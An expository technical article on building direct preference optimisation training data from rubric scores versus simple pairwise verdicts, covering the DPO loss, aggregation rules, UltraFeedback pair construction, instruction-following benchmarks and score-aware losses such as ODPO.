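# Rubric feedback as training data for direct preference optimisation, compared with simple pairwise preferences

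## What DPO learns from, and what a rubric adds

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a less compute-intensive substitute for reinforcement learning. It spread quickly, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

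A person or a model has to decide which response in each pair is chosen and which is rejected. In the simplest method, pairwise preference, a judge reads both responses and gives one overall verdict. A judge can instead score each response on a list of criteria, called a rubric. A rubric produces far more information per response but usually takes more work to apply. The DPO loss determines how much of that information can reach the trained model, so this section explains the loss first.

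### From demonstrations to comparisons

A newly trained language model continues text. To make it answer requests, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good responses to prompts. SFT cannot learn from examples of bad responses. Good responses are also laborious to write, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert response.

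Such a judgement gives a preference pair, written $(x, y_w, y_l)$: a prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. To learn from pairs one needs some account of how preferences arise, and most work in this area borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams from their results. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

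$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use this formula, has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, adjusting it until the observed verdicts become probable under Bradley-Terry. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward. *Preferences*, a documentation page from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes RLHF as more flexible, and DPO as needing less computation and no separate reward model.

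### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF. The model in training, called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, should earn high reward without drifting too far from a frozen starting copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model that came out of SFT. A parameter $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution, the policy $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

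The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so the solution looks useless at first.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \dfrac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

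Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it is the same in both rewards and drops out. What remains is a formula for the probability of a verdict in terms of quantities that anyone with the two models can compute. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset. For one pair it reads:

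$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $s(y)$ compares the policy with the reference model on one response. It is positive if training has made that response more probable and negative if less. Multiplied by $\beta$, it acts as a reward that the policy itself defines. The expression inside the sigmoid is the implicit reward margin, which measures how much more strongly the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in probabilities produces a given margin, so the policy stays closer to where it began. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

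At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the sigmoid gives 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −120 to −118 and lowers that of the rejected response from −110 to −113. The log-ratios are now +2 and −3, a difference of 5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit reward margin is 0.5, the sigmoid gives 0.62, and the loss falls to about 0.47.

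The same loss can also arise when both responses become less likely. If the chosen response's log-probability falls from −120 to −124 and the rejected one's falls from −110 to −119, the difference between the two changes is again 5. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both probabilities fall and the rejected one falls further, as familiar in DPO training. The lost probability probably goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data, and the practical effect of this is still not well understood.

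### What the gradient leaves out

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each training step moves the model's weights. For one pair, with $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ standing for $\beta$ times the log-ratio, it is:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

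The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front weights the step. It equals 0.5 at the start of training, about 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and about 0.12 at a margin of 2, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have less and less effect. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler objective that raised one probability and lowered the other without this weight, the model's summaries of forum posts broke down into the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

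The weight depends on the model's current margin on the pair, and the label only determines which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. A pair whose rejected answer has a clumsy last sentence therefore gets the same weight as one whose rejected answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, if the model's margin is the same on both. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among DPO's main limitations and adds that most existing methods share it. The loss also keeps shrinking as long as the margin grows, so there is no point at which a narrow win counts as learned well enough.

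Pairwise data can reflect strength of preference when many raters judge the same two responses. If sixty out of a hundred raters prefer the first, the dataset holds sixty pairs that favour it and forty that favour the second, so the fitted margin is modest. A dataset with only one verdict per pair lacks this information.

A pairwise label also leaves out the reason for the preference. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and DPO applies one weight to the entire sum. Training therefore pushes up every token of the chosen response, including those in its weakest paragraph, and pushes down every token of the rejected response, including those in its best. Liu and colleagues describe the original method as treating full responses as atomic units. However, if the two responses open with identical text, the pushes on that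 opening cancel exactly and training acts only on what follows, which becomes important when people write pairs deliberately.

The model can learn the reason for a preference only from patterns across many pairs. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be more accurate and longer, training rewards both accuracy and length.

### What a rubric records

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs, split into parts that a judge can check independently. The idea comes from educational testing, where a marking scheme lets two examiners give the same essay the same grade.

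Rubrics for language models differ mainly in how finely they grade quality and whether their criteria change with the prompt. A fixed rubric applies the same criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty on a scale of one to five, to every prompt. The public preference dataset UltraFeedback was built with a fixed rubric. A checklist is a set of yes/no requirements, usually written for one instruction. A response receives a criterion score on each criterion, and these are combined into its aggregate score. The score gap is the difference between two responses' aggregate scores.

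A holistic judge, by contrast, gives one overall verdict. Its criteria go unrecorded and can shift without anyone noticing. Rafailov and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt changed which model GPT-4 favoured when it compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning. When asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 preferred the DPO summary 47% of the time. When the prompt added that a good summary is concise and leaves out irrelevant detail, the figure rose to 54%. Human raters preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time.

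A judge can use a rubric or give an overall (holistic) verdict, and can score each response alone (pointwise) or compare two responses (pairwise). All four combinations exist. For example, a holistic judge can give a single response four stars, and a judge with a rubric can compare two responses criterion by criterion. Much of the literature compares pointwise rubric scores with pairwise holistic verdicts, which changes both the use of a rubric and the number of responses judged together.

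An example shows what each kind of label contains. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes an instruction that it breaks down into eight yes/no questions. The instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each beginning with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number. It also asks for a two-sentence summary after the reviews. Hypothetical response A does everything except that its summary has three sentences. Hypothetical response B is livelier to read, but two of its reviews have two sentences, seven of the ten are positive, and the customer numbers are missing.

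| Requirement | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Contains hotel reviews | yes | yes |
| Exactly ten reviews, ten customers | yes | yes |
| Each review is one sentence | yes | no |
| Five positive, five negative | yes | no |
| Each starts with "CUSTOMER" and a number | yes | no |
| A summary follows | yes | yes |
| The summary has two sentences | no | yes |
| The summary reflects the reviews | yes | yes |

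A holistic judge would probably choose A, though one who enjoyed B's prose might not, and either choice is recorded as one bit. The checklist gives sixteen answers, scores of 7/8 for A and 5/8 for B, and a score gap of 0.25. Yet if both judges favour A, standard DPO receives the same training example from each: this prompt, A chosen, B rejected. Training then pushes up the likelihood of A's overlong summary along with the rest of A, and pushes down that of B's correct summary, even though B passed that checklist item.

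### Where the criteria can enter

There are still four places where the people who build a dataset or a training run can put a rubric to work.

1. The label. The response with the higher aggregate score becomes the chosen one. The rubric makes a difference here only where it picks another winner than a holistic judge would.
2. The choice of pairs. With scores for many responses, one can keep the pairs with a wide score gap, say, or drop those where the criteria disagree.
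3. The text of the responses. A writer, human or model, can revise a response until it meets a criterion it had failed, or spoil a good one in a single respect. The two versions then differ in little besides that criterion, which brings some of the missing reason back into the data.
4. The loss, if somebody alters it so that a score gap or a criterion score enters the formula as a number.

Chen and colleagues find that work on preference optimisation mostly uses rubrics indirectly, in constructing and selecting the pairs.

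"Rubric against pairwise" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the comparison, because standard DPO trains on pairs in both cases and the experiments compare ways of making them. Suppose a rubric and a holistic judge label the same 1,000 pairs and agree on 850. The two training sets then differ in 150 examples, and any difference between the resulting models has to come from those examples. A large gain in such an experiment suggests that either the disputed pairs mattered a great deal or something besides the labels also changed.

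### The benchmarks

The experiments also differ in how they measure success, and a handful of tests recur.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check. There are 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Papers report either the share of individual instructions a model follows or the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 84% on the first measure and 77% on the second. A "loose" version of either score ignores stray formatting and an introductory or closing line.

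InFoBench, the source of the hotel example, has 500 instructions with 2,250 yes/no questions, and its metric is the proportion of questions answered yes. Qin and colleagues had three experts mark responses using these questions and also with an overall score from 1 to 5. The experts agreed with one another more often when they used the questions, especially on the harder instructions.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 820 instructions at five levels of difficulty, with each level adding one more constraint. Its hard satisfaction rate counts a response only if it meets all the constraints, while the soft rate is the average share of constraints met. Programs check some of the responses, and a strong model judges the rest.

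AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 Turbo judge to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and reports the model's win rate. The judge is biased towards longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise and then to be verbose, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their corrected version uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both responses were the same length, which narrows the range to 41.9–51.6%. If a DPO experiment reports only the uncorrected win rate, an increase may just mean that the model's responses have become longer.

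Arena-Hard works similarly, using 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues selected from real users' questions to chatbots (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). The judge compares each pair of responses in both orders and grades its preference on a five-point scale. A Bradley-Terry fit then converts the grades into model scores.

Of these tests, InFoBench and FollowBench score responses requirement by requirement, much as a checklist does, so they suit a model whose training pairs came from checklists. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use holistic pairwise verdicts, so they suit a model trained on simple pairwise preferences. An advantage on both kinds of test is better evidence than an advantage only on the kind that resembles the model's training labels.

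*RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, and a reward model succeeds when it gives the chosen one the higher score. The benchmark also tests DPO-trained models, using their log-ratios as the reward.

The standard test for code is HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems in which a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which keeps the problems and adds automatically generated tests, about 764 per problem according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The added tests exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original ones.

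Results on such problems usually appear as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. With $n$ samples for a problem, $c$ of them correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. If 3 of 10 samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92.

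## Turning several scores into one chosen and one rejected response

A judge usually scores every response on every criterion, and a formula combines each response's scores into an aggregate score. The person building the dataset then ranks the responses by aggregate score and takes a high-ranked one as chosen and a lower-ranked one as rejected. The formula deserves the most attention because changing it can swap the chosen and rejected responses even if the judge's scores stay the same.

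### Formulas for the aggregate score

Let $s_k(y)$ be the score of response $y$ on criterion $k$, with $K$ criteria in all. The simplest aggregate score is the plain mean:

$$S(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k(y)$$

The weighted mean gives each criterion a weight $w_k$ according to its importance:

$$S(y)=\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Under both formulas, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Often nobody wants that trade. If a program has to run on a machine that lacks a certain library, good documentation does not compensate for importing the library. The lexicographic rule blocks such trades. Its name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. Let $h(y)$ be the number of hard requirements that a response meets, and $g(y)$ the mean score of its graded qualities. Response A then beats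 response B if

$$h(A)>h(B),\quad\text{or}\quad h(A)=h(B)\ \text{and}\ g(A)>g(B)$$

The single score $S(y)=M\,h(y)+g(y)$ gives the same order, as long as $M$ exceeds the full range of $g$. For grades from 0 to 100, $M=101$ is enough. The gaps between these scores mean little, though, because they depend mostly on the choice of $M$.

One can also ignore the size of the scores and simply count the criteria on which each response does better.

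Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that imports no code from other modules and includes a docstring (a short description inside the function). A judge scores two responses out of 100.

| Criterion | Response A | Response B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 95 | 80 | +15 |
| No imports | 20 | 100 | −80 |
| Docstring | 90 | 40 | +50 |

The rules disagree about which response to train towards:

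| Rule | A | B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 68.3 | 73.3 | B |
| Number of criteria won | 2 | 1 | A |
| Weighted mean, weights 100/60/40 | 71.5 | 78 | B |
| Weighted mean, weights 100/20/40 | 84.4 | 72.5 | A |
| Lexicographic, "no imports" as the hard requirement | fails | passes | B |
| Lexicographic, correctness of at least 90 as the hard requirement | passes | fails | A |

B has the higher plain mean because its 80-point lead on imports is larger than A's two leads combined. A wins on more criteria, but counting wins treats that 80-point lead the same as a one-point lead. With the weights for correctness and docstring held at 100 and 40, B overtakes A on the weighted mean when the weight on imports passes 43.75. A leads by a third of a point at a weight of 43. At 44, B leads by a tenth of a point, so the chosen and rejected responses swap and every gradient step on the pair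 reverses direction.

A criterion's influence can also depend on how widely its scores vary, as well as on its assigned weight. If a judge gives almost every response between 80 and 95 for correctness but uses both ends of the scale for imports, the imports criterion will decide most pairs even when all weights are equal. Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation before averaging corrects this, but it also magnifies noise on any criterion where the responses barely differ.

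The choice of formula matters only for pairs on which the criteria disagree. When one response is at least as good as the other on every criterion, no rule in the table would prefer the worse one. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) uses the term preference-pair conflict rate for the share of pairs on which the objectives disagree, in a dataset with labels for two objectives. A builder who has the criterion scores can compute this rate before training, and if it is only 3%, the choice of formula deserves little effort.

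A mathematical result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) supports using the mean. The paper studies groups of users with different reward functions, and criteria can stand in for the groups. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves that group's Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged, so a sound formula for combining rewards should give the same ranking after such a shift. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) does so. Ranking responses by their worst score can give a different order after a shift. In the coding example, A's worst score is 20 and B's is 40, so B wins. If both responses get 60 more points for imports, A's worst score becomes 80 and A wins.

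The argument is weaker for rubrics than for users. Many rubrics define each score in words, so adding 60 points to every score for one criterion would change what those scores mean. With such a rubric, rejecting any response that fails on safety is coherent, whatever the theorem implies about anonymous preferences.

### How UltraFeedback makes its pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built *UltraFeedback*, a dataset used in many DPO experiments, from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and took one response from each. They also gave each model a randomly drawn principle to follow, such as honesty, to make the responses more varied.

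GPT-4 then assessed the responses in two separate ways. In one, it received all four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The instructions described each score and required GPT-4 to give its reasons. In the other, it received a single response, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. GPT-4 did not calculate this overall score from the four aspect scores.

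DPO needs pairs, and the best-known way of making them comes from Zephyr, a chat model with seven billion parameters. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) took the highest-scoring of the four responses as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-scoring response, to make the data more diverse and the training objective harder. Other researchers have reused the resulting "binarised" dataset many times.

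The Zephyr paper describes the chosen response as the one with the highest mean score, but the released data differ. According to the *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, from the data annotation company Argilla, Zephyr's training pairs used the overall score from the critique. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) also describes the binarised version as choosing the response with the highest overall score. So the most familiar rubric dataset, in its usual form, passes no aspect scores to DPO. Its labels come from overall scores that a judge gave to one response at a time.

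In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of choosing the rejected response. They had 30 open-weight models respond to the UltraFeedback prompts. A judge model scored responses from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects, and the response with the higher unweighted mean in each pair became the chosen one. They then used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on the pairs from each selection rule, and averaged its results on four benchmarks: IFEval, AlpacaEval 2, and tests of school mathematics and truthfulness. Before DPO, the model averaged 0.506.

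| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Change in average |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | +0.036 |
| Two random responses | 2 | +0.046 |
| Best of 30 against worst of 30 | 30 | +0.111 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of 0.008 or more as significant, so Zephyr's rule did slightly worse than picking two responses at random. Pairing the best response with the worst gave about three times the gain, partly because the best and worst of 30 responses differ more than the best and worst of four. This rule raised AlpacaEval 2 by 0.289 and truthfulness by 0.150, but wide score gaps on general aspects did not teach the model to obey checkable instructions, and IFEval fell by 0.016.

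### Averaged aspects against one overall score

UltraFeedback has both kinds of score for the same responses, so it allows a fairly direct comparison between a rubric and a holistic judge. Cui and colleagues made this comparison by training two reward models from LLaMA2-13B on 749,702 pairs, 340,025 of them from UltraFeedback. For the UltraFeedback pairs, one model used the mean of the four aspect scores and the other used the overall score. Cui and colleagues then measured how often each model agreed with human preferences in four other datasets.

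| Scores used in training | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT | Summarisation | Stanford SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of four aspects | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| Overall score | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% |

The averaged aspects came out 1.1 points ahead, but about three quarters of that lead comes from a single dataset, WebGPT, which contains answers to questions that the model researched on the web. WebGPT may be the fairest test of generalisation, because it was the only one of the four datasets with no pairs in the training data.

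Cui and colleagues suggest that scoring the aspects separately may give a more precise assessment. They also suggest that the aspect scores may be more consistent, because GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it gave them but saw only one response at a time when it gave the overall scores. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The scores also affected more than the labels, because the loss for these reward models included a margin term based on the difference between the scores. The result may therefore not carry over to standard DPO, which doesn't use that difference.

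Argilla ran a comparison using DPO itself. While browsing UltraFeedback, its staff found responses with an overall score of 10, the highest possible, alongside scathing critiques. They identified about 2,000 problematic examples. To avoid this problem, they made new pairs from the average of the aspect scores and trained a model called Notus from the same starting model and with the same recipe as Zephyr, changing only the preference dataset.

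| | Zephyr (overall score) | Notus (averaged aspects) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |

MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades. The AlpacaEval figures come from the older version of the test, which used a weaker baseline model and did not correct for length. Tunstall and colleagues report a standard error of about one point for Zephyr's win rate, which is larger than the difference between the models. Both models also scored close to the top of the scale. The academic results are hard to interpret too, because UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the seven tests.

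More surprisingly, the two methods picked a different chosen response for about half the prompts. Two unrelated rankings of four responses would disagree about the winner 75% of the time, so the two kinds of score agree only moderately. The faulty scores can't account for this, because they affect at most 2,000 prompts, or about 3% of the dataset. Many of the changes were probably between two good responses with nearly equal scores, though the model card doesn't break them down.

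Changing half the chosen responses therefore made almost no difference to chat benchmark results. Either the two sets of labels were about equally good, or these benchmarks were too crude to show the difference. The faulty scores also make the comparison less reliable, because a response that deserved a 1 but received a 10 would have done disproportionate harm as the chosen response in a pair. Argilla did not settle which kind of score works better on repaired data.

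### One label per criterion

A builder can also skip the aggregate score and derive a separate label from each criterion. The pair from the coding example then enters the dataset three times, with A chosen for correctness and for the docstring, and B chosen for the imports. The DPO loss has no input for the criterion, so the three labels differ only in which response they mark as chosen.

What does the model learn from a pair that carries contradictory labels? Let $m$ be the implicit reward margin in favour of A, and $p$ the share of the labels that favour A. The average loss on the pair is

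$$L(m)=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, which gives

$$L'(m)=-p\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)+(1-p)\,\sigma(m)=\sigma(m)-p$$

The loss reaches its minimum where $\sigma(m)=p$. Solving for the margin gives

$$m^*=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best margin is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if two of three criteria favour A, about 1.10 if three of four do, and zero if they split evenly. If all the labels favour A, then $p=1$ and the derivative $\sigma(m)-1$ is negative for every $m$, so there is no finite optimum, as with any ordinary DPO pair.

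Aggregation puts every pair in that last category. In the coding example, the plain mean turns the three scores into a single label for B, and the loss then rewards an ever larger margin for B, although A did better on two of the three criteria. Pooled labels instead give contested pairs a finite target margin without changing the loss function. This may help against overfitting, a known weakness of DPO. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) mentions overfitting as the reason for IPO, a later loss.

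Even the finite target can imply a large change in the model, depending on $\beta$. If the labels favour A over B two to one, the target margin is $\ln 2$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that margin makes the model's odds of A over B $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the reference model's odds. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor is only 4.

Pooling also discards the size of each lead. Suppose the labels carry the weights 100, 60 and 40. The criteria that favour A then hold 70% of the total weight, so the best margin is 0.85 in favour of A. But B had the higher weighted mean under the same weights, 78 to 71.5. Pooled labels do not record B's enormous lead on imports. *iREPO* (2024) gets a graded target differently, by replacing the win-or-lose label with a log-odds value calculated from the two responses' UltraFeedback scores.

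The formula for $m^*$ assumes that the model can adjust the margin on each pair independently. A real network uses the same weights for all pairs, so its margins will differ from the formula, but the general pattern does appear in experiments. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, trained two small models on questions about global issues, with preferences that followed the distribution of opinion within a country. During training, the margins for the majority's preferences grew, while those for the minority's preferences were negative and kept falling.

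Yao and colleagues explain that opposite labels on the same pair can cancel each other out. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) goes further and treats the two losses as exact opposites. Their gradients are exact opposites only at the start of training, when the margin is zero. At a margin of 2 in favour of A, a label for A pushes the margin up with a gradient of magnitude 0.12, while a label for B pushes it down with a gradient of magnitude 0.88. An evenly split pair therefore holds the margin near zero. If the pair were removed, training on other pairs could push the margin anywhere.

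Pooled labels resemble an older technique called label smoothing, which assumes that a fixed share of all labels is wrong. Its loss has the same form as $L(m)$, with one value of $p$ for the entire dataset. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tested label smoothing as a baseline on the binarised UltraFeedback. Across three models and seven sets of test prompts, label smoothing won less than half of its comparisons against plain DPO in 18 of 21 cases. The paper's own method sets the mixture separately for each pair, using the model's current margin to estimate whether the label is right, reversed or uninformative. It averaged a win rate of 60.5% against DPO over a larger set of 57 tests, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Softening every label equally seems to do harm, so if pooled criterion labels help, the likely reason is that $p$ varies from pair to pair. However, the experiment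 did not test values of $p$ taken from a rubric.

### Which response wins when labels are pooled

Pooling has another effect when there are more than the two responses in the coding example. Shirali and colleagues prove, for groups of users, that DPO given enough data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward.

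In one of their examples, three equally large groups judge a short, a medium and a long summary.

| Reward | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, and no group likes it strongly, but under Bradley-Terry it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. The lead is tiny because Bradley-Terry users sometimes pick the response they like less. Rubric labels don't have this randomness. If the three groups were three criteria and each always favoured the higher score, the medium summary would win two of the three labels against each of the others, with a target margin of 0.69. Pooling labels across criteria can therefore favour a response that is second-best at everything important over one that excels at something.

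The outcome also depends on the mix of alternatives in the dataset. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, doubling the share of an unpopular third response from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO ranks higher. More data doesn't fix this, because the dependence is a property of the Borda count.

Averaging the criterion scores before making the label avoids the problem for any given pair, because the response with the higher average always becomes the chosen one. This is possible because a rubric provides numerical scores. Shirali and colleagues assume that only preferences are available, and they prove that in that setting, a loss that reliably yields the best policy for the average user can use only the pairs on which every group agrees.

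### Can binary labels represent a trade-off?

*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) argues against pairwise training altogether, on the grounds that binary comparisons cannot represent preferences that depend on several competing objectives. Reducing several scores to one comparison discards information about trade-offs. The paper instead proposes a loss over whole lists of responses.

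The argument is clearly right for a single pair. Suppose the coding example is labelled "B chosen" and the weights on correctness and docstring are known to be 100 and 40. One can then infer only that the weight on imports exceeds 43.75, so it could be 44 or 4,000.

A dataset has many pairs, though, and each one narrows the range. In a second pair with equally good docstrings, the chosen response might lead by 30 points on correctness and trail by 50 on imports. Its label implies that 30 × 100 is greater than 50 times the weight on imports, so the weight is below 60. Together, the two labels place the weight between 43.75 and 60. With enough varied pairs, one could recover the weights almost exactly, so binary labels can represent a trade-off, provided that the same weights produced all of them.

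The model still has to learn from the text alone that imports matter, which surely takes more data than if it were given the scores. The labels can also represent only one set of weights at a time, so anyone who later wants a model that gives imports more weight has to relabel the pairs and train again. The argument against binary labels therefore holds where users want different trade-offs, but is much weaker where a developer has settled on one.

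*Helpful or Safe?* looks for such a fixed trade-off in the binarised UltraFeedback by re-scoring 500 random pairs with reward models from other sources. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. A scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly less than chance. The labels seem to favour helpfulness over caution, although nobody stated this as a policy. But the effect is small, and safety was not one of UltraFeedback's four aspects. Cui and colleagues also deliberately added no safety conversations, so a safety score may not measure anything important on many of these prompts.

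The agreement figures for the general-purpose models also indicate how noisy the labels are. Liu, Liu and Cohan found similar figures for models they trained on the binarised UltraFeedback. These models' implicit rewards ranked the chosen response higher in 72–78% of held-out pairs, depending on the model and on $\beta$. The rankings did not match about a quarter of the labels, possibly because the rejected response is picked at random and is often nearly as good as the chosen one.

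### What conflicting pairs do to a criterion

When the chosen response in a pair is worse on some criterion, DPO may train the model to be worse on it too. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) examines this effect for criteria such as length, correctness and safety scores. For small enough updates, these conflicting pairs tend to make the model worse on the criterion and the other pairs tend to make it better, so the net effect depends on the balance between them. In domains where the conflicting pairs dominated, the model got steadily worse on the criterion as their share increased. In one domain the problem corrected itself, as the paper's diagnostic had predicted before training. Giving the conflicting pairs less weight reduced the damage in all four domains of the main comparison and preserved most of what the model learned from the preferences.

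*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) describes the same problem in image generators. When people prefer an image overall that is worse in one respect, DPO can make the model worse in that respect. A common remedy is to keep only pairs in which the chosen image is better on every dimension. This wastes data, according to the paper, and the waste grows quickly with the number of criteria. If pairs of responses of similar quality differed on five unrelated criteria, all five would favour the same response in only one pair in sixteen.

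Contested pairs may also be worth keeping because they can help the model learn. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) compared a method that selects pairs freely with a variant that spent the same labelling budget only on non-conflicting pairs. The conflicting pairs benefited learning, and the unrestricted method selected them often. No model can agree with every objective on such a pair, so some error always remains to learn from. This method tracks the objectives separately when it selects pairs, whereas a pooled dataset doesn't record which criterion favoured which response. A conflicting pair is much more useful when the training method has that information.

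## Loss functions that use the scores as well as the ranking

Several research groups have changed the DPO loss so that it uses a pair's scores as well as its label. To show that the scores help, an experiment needs a plain DPO baseline trained on the same responses and labels. Otherwise, any gain may come from better pairs rather than the new loss.

### Offsets based on the score gap

The simplest change subtracts an offset from the implicit reward margin. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, call the result ODPO. With $m$ for the implicit reward margin and $S$ for the aggregate score, it reads:

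$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}}=-\log\sigma(m-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\,f\big(S(y_w)-S(y_l)\big)$$

The function $f$ increases with the score gap, and $\alpha$ sets how much the gap affects the loss. If $\alpha$ is zero, the loss is the same as in plain DPO.

Plain DPO gives a loss of 0.47 for the pair from the first section whose margin had reached 0.5. An offset of 0.3 lowers the sigmoid's input from 0.5 to 0.2, which raises the loss to 0.60. The weight on the gradient step rises from 0.38 to 0.45, but the step's direction stays the same.

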